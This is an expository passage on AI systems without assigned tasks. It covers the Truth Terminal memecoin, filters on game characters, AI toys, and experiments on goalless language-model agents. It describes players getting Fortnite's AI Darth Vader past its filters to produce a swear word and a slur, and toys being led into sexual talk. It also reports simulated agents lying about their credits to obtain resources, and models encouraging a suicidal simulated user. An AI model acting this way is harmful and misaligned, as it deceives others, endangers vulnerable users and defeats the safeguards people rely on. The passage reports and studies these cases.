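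Botto has two protections against a narrow taste. In training, 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. The system also deliberately shows voters some pictures unlike those it has shown before. Without these pictures, voters would see only what the taste model predicted they would like, and the model's errors would go undetected. To learn whether voting makes the art more or less varied, someone would have to run a second Botto without using the votes.

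### Truth Terminal, which met a market

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes, manifestos and artwork on social media. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist in New Zealand, created it in 2024. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that he asks the bot about its desires and tries to carry them out. The bot's training data included conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*.

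The investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin after an online exchange. In October 2024 it endorsed GOAT, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency built around a joke. Within about a week, GOAT had a market value of nearly $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

Votes on Botto's pictures change what it makes later, but Truth Terminal's earnings went into a wallet, and no one has reported that they were used in its training. Instead, people changed their own behavior to gain something from the bot. The Defiant reports that users began "farming" interactions with it after it suggested a token that only people who had engaged with it could buy. According to CoinDesk (2024), others sent it hundreds of thousands of dollars in rival memecoins, hoping it would promote them.

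Ayrey said in July 2024 that he approved Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared. The bot thus had a human judge, though he decided what to publish rather than what to train on. His approval is also a reason to doubt descriptions of the bot as an independent agent, and it means he shared responsibility for posts that had financial effects.

### How serious the harms are

The $300 million is the coin's latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not an amount that anyone made or lost. But a memecoin earns nothing, so anyone who sells at a profit is paid by a later buyer, and the last buyers lose. Celebrity endorsements can do the same damage, but Truth Terminal shows that a bot can do it even if nobody gave it a financial goal.

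Sameness is a much milder problem, because a single repetitive picture harms nobody. The concern is its effect on culture as a whole, and Elgammal writes that stagnation is "already happening". The loop experiment can't show that, because it removed the people who would normally get bored and stop. Davey and colleagues' study can't show it either, because it measured what models write, not what people write after using them.

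Offensive output is easier to catch than imitation. According to Botto's documentation, the language models that describe its pictures can be "quite foul", so the community chooses from five to ten candidate descriptions. Botto also excludes new models trained narrowly on one artist's style, but its general models have learned from huge numbers of other people's works and could still imitate them. According to the Australian university UTS (2025), OpenAI's earlier models refused to imitate living artists or studios, but the company had relaxed this restriction by the spring of 2025.

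### Filters and artistic freedom

Many companies use filters to block sexual, violent or otherwise offensive images. Artists object that art has always dealt with these subjects, and that a filter can't tell a serious treatment from an exploitative one. An editing tool may refuse a photographer's classical nudes even if they are good enough for a museum. *When AI Becomes the Gatekeeper* also criticizes companies for setting the rules in private and giving users little recourse against an unfair ban. It adds that artists censor themselves because they don't know where the limits are.

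The companies reply that they need firm limits to prevent abuse. Imagine, an image-generation service, concedes that its filters "might limit certain creative possibilities" but calls them crucial for safety. They have a point, because the software receives the request but not the purpose behind it. Someone could use the same words to request a figure study or a fake nude of a classmate. An artist whose request is refused loses the use of one tool, but a fake nude could harm the classmate for years.

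This reply works well for images of real people, but much less well for invented scenes. A painting of an imaginary massacre may upset viewers, but it doesn't expose or impersonate anyone. Companies could therefore block fewer subjects and focus on pictures that could harm an identifiable person.

*When AI Becomes the Gatekeeper* discusses a license that artists could apply for by explaining their intentions and showing samples of their work. The license would give companies some of the context that a filter lacks, but it would also let them decide who counts as an artist. Beginners with no work to show would find it hardest to qualify.

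## Game characters and talking toys

Filters on game characters have a problem similar to the one image filters have with art. Game designers want villains who threaten people, but the player hearing the threat may be nine years old.

### How a character is built

For decades, writers scripted everything a non-player character (NPC) could say. A language model lets the character answer questions nobody prepared for. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research papers on such characters. In the most common design, the game sends one model a long prompt each time the character has to speak.

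For an innkeeper, the prompt would have four parts. The persona describes who she is, such as a widow who distrusts wizards. The game state lists current facts about the game, such as that it's raining and the player is carrying a stolen sword. A short-term memory holds the last few exchanges, and the rules list what she mustn't discuss. The model often replies in a fixed format that the game software can read, so a single reply can have the innkeeper tell the player to get out and make the game lock the door behind him. Developers can add filters that check the player's words before they reach the model and the model's words before they reach the player. But Mian and colleagues found that few of the papers had safety checks that run during the game.

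Some characters also act when nobody is talking to them. In *Pharos Night* (2026), a card and arena game, the software calls the model every five seconds while a character wanders, and interrupts the walk if the character meets a player, a monster or a treasure chest. Researchers have built simulated societies from similar characters.

According to *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026), the memory and behavior of AI game characters often become inconsistent as a story grows complex. The paper proposes having a language model write code that tracks the character's state. An innkeeper who has thrown the player out would then stay angry until the code records a reason to forgive the player.

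Mian and colleagues describe a more cautious design that uses the model only before the game's release. The model writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones, and a simple program picks among them during play. Developers can read every line before a player hears it, but the character can't answer unexpected questions.

### A villain can be in character and still do harm

Suppose a vampire in a game tells a player, "I know where you sleep, and I will come for you tonight." This is good dialogue if the player is hunting him, but cruel if the player is a child who has just said she is home alone and frightened. A filter that checks only the sentence has to allow it in both cases or block it in both. A better filter would need information about who is playing, which games often don't have.

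Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well language models play characters of different morals. They used 800 characters, from heroes such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king in *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, and continued the story. Language models then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated it from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

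S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character who speaks twice, with one inconsistency rated 2 and another rated 1, scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.6.

The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for the villains. Most of the drop came between well-meaning characters with flaws (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). Models often replaced a villain's scheming with plain aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models not to deceive or manipulate. They found that heavily safety-trained models did particularly badly, which fits this explanation, though those models also differ from the others in other ways.

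The formula doesn't measure how a character affects the listener. A model playing Joffrey loses no points for terrifying a child, but would probably lose several for stopping to ask whether she's all right. Neither a high score nor a low one is therefore evidence that a character is safe. A model that turns a subtle manipulator into a shouting bully is less faithful to the character, but no kinder. Similarly, Meta's success in getting its characters to follow their instructions more closely isn't evidence that they are safe.

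### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, its online shooting game. Players could recruit him to their squad and speak to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and he spoke them in a synthetic version of the late James Earl Jones's voice, used with his family's permission.

Epic had set up several safeguards for the character, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Gemini has adjustable safety settings, and Epic added its own instructions and filters. Someone who searched the game's code found a list of forbidden subjects, including sex and romance, politics and negative body image. If a player kept trying to make Vader break the rules, he would leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. For children, the feature was off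 unless a parent or guardian turned it on. Players could also report what he said.

Players quickly got past the filters. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time and that by 8:30 people were sharing a clip of him swearing. About 40 minutes later, another clip showed him using an anti-gay slur. Epic announced a fix at 11:19.

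Neither trick took technical skill. In the first clip, a player swore at Vader and he repeated the word while telling her that "such vulgarity does not become you". In the second, a player asked an innocent-sounding question whose correct answer was also a slur. The list of forbidden subjects didn't help, because neither conversation was about one of them. Vader was also in character when he swore, since a player would expect him to scold her.

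Epic told players that the swearing "shouldn't happen again" and that it had changed how Vader responded to the question that prompted the slur. It's easy to block a known word, but players can keep looking for new ones. PC Gamer mentions another trick, which uses a name that looks harmless in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. A filter that checks only the written text could miss it.

The rule that makes Vader leave ends the interaction, whereas many companion apps try to prolong it when a user says goodbye. The rule gives the character a stopping point and gives players who want to keep him a reason to behave. But it applies only after repeated attempts, and one success is enough to produce an embarrassing clip.

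The harm was fairly mild. OECD's *Fortnite AI Incident*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists it as psychological and reputational. The players in the clips were trying to make Vader say something rude and were delighted when he did. The harm was worse for people who came across the slur without asking for it, and for Disney, which had lent the game one of its best-known characters.

### Epic's rules for other people's characters

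Fortnite players can build their own games, called islands. In April 2026, Epic released an experimental tool for adding talking characters to these islands (Epic Games, *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations*, 2026). The creator writes a persona and picks a voice. The character remembers what has happened in the session, and the creator's code can update its prompt during play, for instance with the player's statistics. A newer Gemini model writes the replies, and Epic adds its own safety layers. At first, creators could test these characters but not publish them.

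In Epic's example, a player has to convince a character that they are worthy of entering a tournament before the city gates will open. This gives the conversation a success criterion, and a player who meets it by tricking the model has arguably played the game well.

Epic forbids creators to use the tool for three things:

- a persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance
- a persona that plays a date, a romantic partner or another intimate companion
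- attempts to get around Epic's safety systems

Creators who break these rules can lose their accounts. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) also require a persona to suit the island's age rating. Creators may include occasional mild swearing and some horror that isn't intense or sustained. They may not include any hateful language, a rule that Epic's own Vader character would have broken on its first morning.

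The bans on romance and mental health guidance keep creators from building companion chatbots inside Fortnite. They are easier to enforce than a ban on frightening dialogue, since a reviewer can read the persona and see what it's for. But they cover only what the creator designs. A player can still tell the gatekeeper that they want to die, and the character's reply then depends on the model and the safety layers.

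Epic also offers island creators what it calls engagement payouts. Once creators can publish talking characters, they may have a financial reason to make characters that players find hard to leave, the same incentive companion apps already have.

### AI Dungeon and private stories

Many people use language models to write stories that nobody else is meant to read. AI Dungeon, a text game by Latitude, continues whatever adventure the player types. In 2021 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In May of that year, WIRED reported that some players had been generating sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI had told Latitude to stop it.

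Latitude introduced a filter and planned to have staff review the stories it flagged. Players protested because the filter flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and because staff might read stories they had thought were private.

Even a more accurate filter would have flagged many innocent stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players write a million stories a week and one in 1,000 contains forbidden material. A filter that catches 95% of those stories and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 by mistake. Staff would read more than ten innocent private stories for each forbidden one.

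Later in 2021, Latitude stopped suspending players over unpublished solo stories and focused on preventing the model from writing the forbidden material. This protects privacy much better because nobody has to read the story, and a wrongly blocked sentence annoys the player only briefly. However, it also means Latitude no longer identifies players who repeatedly try to get the model to write such material.

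### Toys that hold a conversation

Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold in 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Newer toys use language models like those behind chatbots for adults. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four of these newer toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One couldn't stay connected to the internet, and the report describes how the other three behaved.

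The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In short conversations it usually gave a little information about adult subjects and then changed the topic, though it told researchers where to find knives and pills. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in graphic detail. The researchers had raised the subject, but the bear introduced sexual ideas they hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the questions they asked.

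The other toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the chatbot Grok, would discuss Norse myths about winning glory by dying in battle, but when a researcher asked about having weapons as a Norse warrior, it suggested an adventure without any. Miko 3, a small robot, usually remembered nothing from one question to the next. This makes it a less interesting companion, but also harder to lead gradually toward a bad subject.

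Miko 3 shared some features with companion apps. It rewarded daily use with "gems" that a child could exchange for stickers. When a researcher said they had to leave, it once answered, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you." Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Miko 3 and two other toys, and rates the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that toys in these tests agreed when told that they were a child's best friend.

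### What the makers and lawmakers did

FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys after PIRG's report in November 2025, and OpenAI suspended the company for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. The bear was back on sale by November 27, two weeks after the report came out, according to a photo caption in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025).

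Kumma's two-week repair or later changes to the toy seem to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo had also promised a careful review after PIRG's 2025 tests, but its talking plastic bunny, made for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. The filters in the bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on.

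Kumma's improvement suggests that companies can fix the worst of these problems if they try. It also shows that outside testers can get results without first defining a good toy, since everyone agrees that a toy bear shouldn't explain sex to a small child. These tests are less useful for deciding how fond of the bear a child should become.

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it has let toy companies build its models into products for much younger children. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show that they're safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site.

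California has gone further with SB 867, which bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots until January 1, 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, after the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to the California State Senate. The pause in sales had not yet begun in early December, according to Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026). The law defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16, so it could ban a Darth Vader doll that chats about school but doesn't apply to the Vader in Fortnite.

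Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the ban only postpones the question of how to make these toys safe. It also criticizes a draft that covered products for anyone under 18, because it thought this could include tutoring tools. The final law has a lower age limit. Postponement is reasonable if researchers use the four years to study how the toys affect children, but the ban also removes from California's shops the toys they would need to study.

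### Why the harm looks milder than with companion apps

Families have accused companion apps of contributing to deaths. The tests of AI toys show what the toys can say to adult researchers, and the problems on Vader's first day were mostly bad language. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 867's author nevertheless cites Sewell Setzer's death and argues that the same technology is now going into toys. Whether that comparison is fair depends on why game characters have done less harm.

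Short sessions probably help. Kumma behaved much better in its first few minutes, and players have little time between gunfights to grow attached to Vader. But short sessions don't prevent every failure, and players got Vader to swear within an hour and a half of his release. Toy use isn't necessarily brief, either. Common Sense Media mentions toys that limit free use to 30 hours a month, about an hour a day, while adults in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged just over five minutes a day.

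Vader might also be safer because everyone knows he is fictional. A famous fictional name offers little protection by itself, though, since Sewell's favorite characters came from *Game of Thrones*. The topics of conversation may matter more. Vader mostly talks about *Star Wars* and the match, whereas a companion asks about the user's day and, according to Garcia's complaint, may insist that it's a real person. Children aged 5 and under can't reliably tell AI from real people, according to Common Sense Media, so they may not realize that a talking bear is fictional.

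The strongest protection may be that a game ends. When the match is over, Vader is gone, and the player has no shared history to feel guilty about abandoning. The new Fortnite characters likewise remember only the current session, while companions are supposed to remember the user for months. A toy can also lack this protection, because the child still has it after playtime.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Players also spend far less time talking to game characters than companion users spend talking to theirs, and they aren't usually looking for comfort. Researchers could give adults versions of the same character with or without long-term memory, and with or without a fixed ending, then measure attachment after a month. Until they do, the good record of game characters is weak evidence about a character that a player can take home and talk to every night.

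## What language models do when given no task

Talking toys and game characters are given a role. Researchers have also run language models with no role and no task, or with nothing to do but talk. These experiments help test the idea that systems without goals are safer.

That idea rests on an argument about why goals are dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would develop some of the same habits, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this claim and called it "instrumental convergence". Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system could seek them even if nobody told it to value them.

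Suppose a system cares only about booking a flight, and values success at 1 and failure at 0. If it lets someone switch it off halfway, it will fail. If it stops them, it has a 90% chance of success. Resisting is therefore worth 0.9 more to it than giving in. Now take the goal away, so that the system values every outcome equally, at some number c. Whatever it does, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the various outcomes, it can expect

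p₁c + p₂c + … + pₙc = c

because the probabilities add up to 1. It gains nothing by resisting shutdown or by collecting money.

This reasoning is correct, but a system that is indifferent to everything also has no reason to avoid doing harm, or to warn a user about a dangerous mix of medicines. The argument also applies only to a system with no goals, and a system with no assigned task may still have goals.

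### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran each of six commercial language models three times without a task, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with that note and the earlier history. The model could only save text in a small database and message a human operator, who only replied to its messages.

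The runs fell into three patterns. In seven of them, the model gave itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior. One Gemini model predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes. In the other seven runs, the model philosophized about what it was. One Claude Opus model considered the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

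| Model | Runs with a project | Runs with self-experiments | Runs with philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the o3 runs, the model was told to do what it wanted, and it decided to build up a store of knowledge, starting with ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good paths with a scent, and programmers have copied this in algorithms that search for short routes. In the third to fifth cycles, the model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths and outlined the algorithm. It then analyzed a simple case with two paths, planned an experiment and wrote a program to run it. It couldn't run code, so in the last cycle it worked through the program step by step, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

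This model behaved much as it would have if someone had given it a task. It predicted that its algorithm would fail less often than the standard version, which gave it a criterion for success. So o3 and GPT-5, at least, could have a goal without being given a task.

The differences between models are probably real, although three runs per model is a small sample. Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If every run had the same chance of each pattern as the 18 runs overall, any one model would do this about 13% of the time, and the probability of three models doing it would be only about 3%. Szeider ran the models at low temperatures, which makes repeated runs more alike, so the settings may exaggerate the differences. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok ran at a temperature of zero and still showed all three patterns.

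The models also had more guidance than "no task" suggests. The prompt described each one as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is close to a task. The operator's answers also guided the models. In one Gemini run, the operator said the purpose was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the model then chose emergence as its topic.

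No model asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session. This is mildly reassuring, since any of them could have asked the operator for more tools, and the ability to run code would clearly have been useful to the o3 model. But there were few resources to acquire, and nobody threatened to switch a model off in the middle of its project, so the experiment can't show what the same models would do with access to money or under threat of shutdown.

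### Two copies of a model in conversation

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried a simpler arrangement in which two copies of the same model talk to each other after open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, describes the results.

In at least 90% of conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analyzed, 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from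 many starting points. It had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls a "surreal night" of reading the transcripts.

Conversations between two copies of a model may exaggerate small tendencies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares them with AI image loops, which also drift when a system's output becomes its next input. Hypothetically, if each reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as enthusiastic as the first. A human partner would normally change the subject well before that point.

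When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns, usually after they had discussed some philosophy and thanked each other but before any bliss. So the strangest behavior depended on the conversation having no stopping point, and conversations with companion chatbots don't have one either.

A task doesn't always prevent this behavior. Anthropic ran automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and the model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In one, the model started by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

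Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of models for its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

| Model | Most common topic | Frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation (55%) |

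Spiritual bliss disappeared entirely starting with the 4.5 generation, so what a model does without a task can change a lot between versions. The newer models' conversations were no more purposeful, however. According to Anthropic, some pairs began by inventing a small task, such as a question to explore together, but dropped it within a few turns and then tried to end the conversation or repeated themselves.

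Szeider's models stayed focused much better, possibly because each had a memory and wrote itself a plan at the end of every cycle. An idea from the second cycle was therefore still available in the ninth. Whether the same Claude model pursues a question for hours or exchanges emojis might depend on whether it has a memory and written plans.

Szeider's results give a reason to be careful about taking the models' talk of consciousness as a sign that they have experiences. He asked each model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much experience the models in his 18 runs had. The ratings depended heavily on which model gave them, and the same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another.

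### Do other models have their own endings?

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for similar end states in models from several companies. Two models, sometimes copies of the same one, discussed a controversial topic for 20 turns, with one supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The conversation wasn't entirely free, but neither model could win and there was no answer to reach.

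Ko and Geiping represented each reply's meaning as an embedding and removed the part due to the topic. Conversations between copies of the same model started close together and moved toward a different region for each model. The pattern remained when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate format didn't cause it. Repeated runs also ended in similar places.

To measure how separate these regions are, the researchers calculated a score for each model:

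S = D / W

W is the average squared distance of a model's final replies from their center. D is the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the most similar other model. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take this as evidence that the regions are separate.

But nearly any two sets of replies would score above 1, because D includes the spread of both sets as well as the gap between them. Suppose two identical models each give final replies at positions 0 and 2 on a line. The center is 1, so W is 1. The four squared distances between the sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so D is 2 and the score is 2, even though the models don't differ. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2.

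The differences in style are more convincing. A language model rated each turn for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement, and Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest score was 0.12. This matches Anthropic's card, where Haiku was the only Claude model that mostly commented on the conversation itself.

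When two different models had an open-ended conversation, each usually moved toward the other's style, but some models moved much further than others. Ko and Geiping measured this shift on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual position. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself.

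### Coding compared with confiding

In companion apps, the model talks with a person. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between conversations with and without tasks. It examines whether a model stays in its default persona, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the models' internal activations. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction inside the model that they call the Assistant Axis. The further a reply lies along this axis, the more assistant-like the model's internal state is. Reviewers and consultants are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

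Other language models then played users in four kinds of conversation: coding, help with writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The researchers ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing, the tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved well away from it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. All three tested models drifted, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

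The model seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written. Embeddings of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The messages should have predicted the size of each move much better if every emotional message pushed the model a little further away. A practical question can therefore bring the model back toward the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal financial information and returned to that range after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated attempts.

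Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models in their default persona. But debugging a program differs from talking about a trauma in its subject and the user's emotions, as well as in having a task. Some requests with a clear product, such as a piece of writing in a particular voice, also caused drift. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the subject the same, for example by comparing users who want help writing a eulogy for their father with users who just want to talk about him.

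#### Does drift do harm?

A chatbot that sounds less like an assistant is more likely to give harmful answers, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular role also matters. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

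That experiment used assigned roles, so it doesn't show how often harm follows when a model drifts on its own. Lu and colleagues give only a few example conversations of such drift, but they are worrying. When one simulated user said their family was concerned about their theories of AI consciousness, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Another simulated user, who was lonely and had become attached to Llama, said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama encouraged them and missed that they might be suicidal. These failures resemble the allegations in the ChatGPT lawsuits, although the users were simulated and the models were weaker than the leading commercial ones.

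The researchers could prevent much of this by limiting how far the model's internal state could move, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5.

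Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that try to make a model misbehave by having it play a bad character. It didn't lower the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, math, following instructions and emotional intelligence. In the example conversations, the capped models still offered sympathy but also suggested talking to other people.

A company that sells AI companions might not want this remedy, because it keeps the model close to an assistant persona and the company is selling a different one. The company could instead try to find the normal range of its own character and keep the model within that range, but this would help only if the character was safe to begin with.

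### Ten agents in a town

None of these experiments gave the models much to gain or lose. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five simulated towns in which agents could steal, vote, make friends and die. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. The agents had long-term memories, more than 120 tools, and access to real news and weather. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four.

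These agents had some goals. Each had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and rules that banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Their energy ran down over time, and they died if it ran out. But the town as a whole had no task to complete, and the agents decided how to spend their days.

The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and acts of arson. The researchers checked deceptions against the simulation's records.

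| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout the run | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude town looks like the safest, but it also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent said it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the records show it still had some. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since the agents misled others to get resources. It may also be an ordinary habit of imitating people who ask for money, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

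The Claude town also lasted much longer than Grok's, which gave its agents more time to lie. Claude's agents committed 18 deceptions over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent per day. Grok's agents committed four over at most about 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10 per agent per day. The two towns therefore had similar rates of deception, although they differed enormously in violence.

GPT-5-mini's agents are a problem for the view that self-preservation follows automatically from having something to do. They needed energy and had the tools to get it, but they didn't do enough to survive. The most likely explanation is that a small model couldn't manage its affairs over several days. If so, its low crime rate is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

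The other agents in a town also seemed to affect behavior. Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Claude agents committed three crimes in the mixed town and none in their own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms around them, which fits Ko and Geiping's finding that models pull each other toward their own style. However, three crimes in more than 8,000 actions is too few to show that the other agents caused Claude's crimes.

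Akkil and colleagues ran each type of town several times but report figures from only one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was consistent across runs but the numbers varied, and they don't claim to rank the models. They mostly used cheaper versions, not each company's best. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes Emergence AI, which ran the study, as an enterprise AI startup. It sells agent technology, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that agents need long tests and extra controls. It has released its logs and prompts, so other researchers can check the reported runs.

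### What takes the place of a task

When nobody sets a task, a model's training determines where it starts. This is the simplest explanation for why o3 built algorithms and Claude Opus discussed its identity when given the same prompt. Developers may not know what their models do by default, because they mostly train and test them on requests. Anthropic discovered the "spiritual bliss" behavior only by letting models talk without a task.

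The surroundings then change this default behavior. A notebook helps a model stick to a project, a chance to stop prevents some of the strangest endings, and a shortage of energy gives agents a reason to collect credits. The energy shortage matters most for the claim that goalless systems are safer. Szeider's models sought no extra resources in a setting where they needed none, while some of the agents in the towns lied to get resources. The settings and models differ too much for a clean comparison, but a system that has to survive still has some reason to seek resources, even without a task.

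The claim still partly holds for ordinary chatbots. Nothing in the Claude conversations looked like a long-term plan, and a model that can't stick to a small task for more than a few turns is unlikely to be plotting against its users. But Llama didn't need a plan to encourage a suicidal user. In a companion app, the user largely steers the conversation, and a user in despair may steer it toward more despair.

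## Designing and testing systems that have no task

Designers built technology without a task long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In the early 2000s, William Gaver, a design researcher in London, noticed that most new technology for the home was designed to help people finish jobs sooner, as if the home were a small workplace. But people at home also browse through books, admire the garden and wonder about things. Gaver wanted technology for this side of life too. He called his approach ludic design, from the Latin word for play, and it means designing for curiosity, exploration and reflection instead of efficiency.

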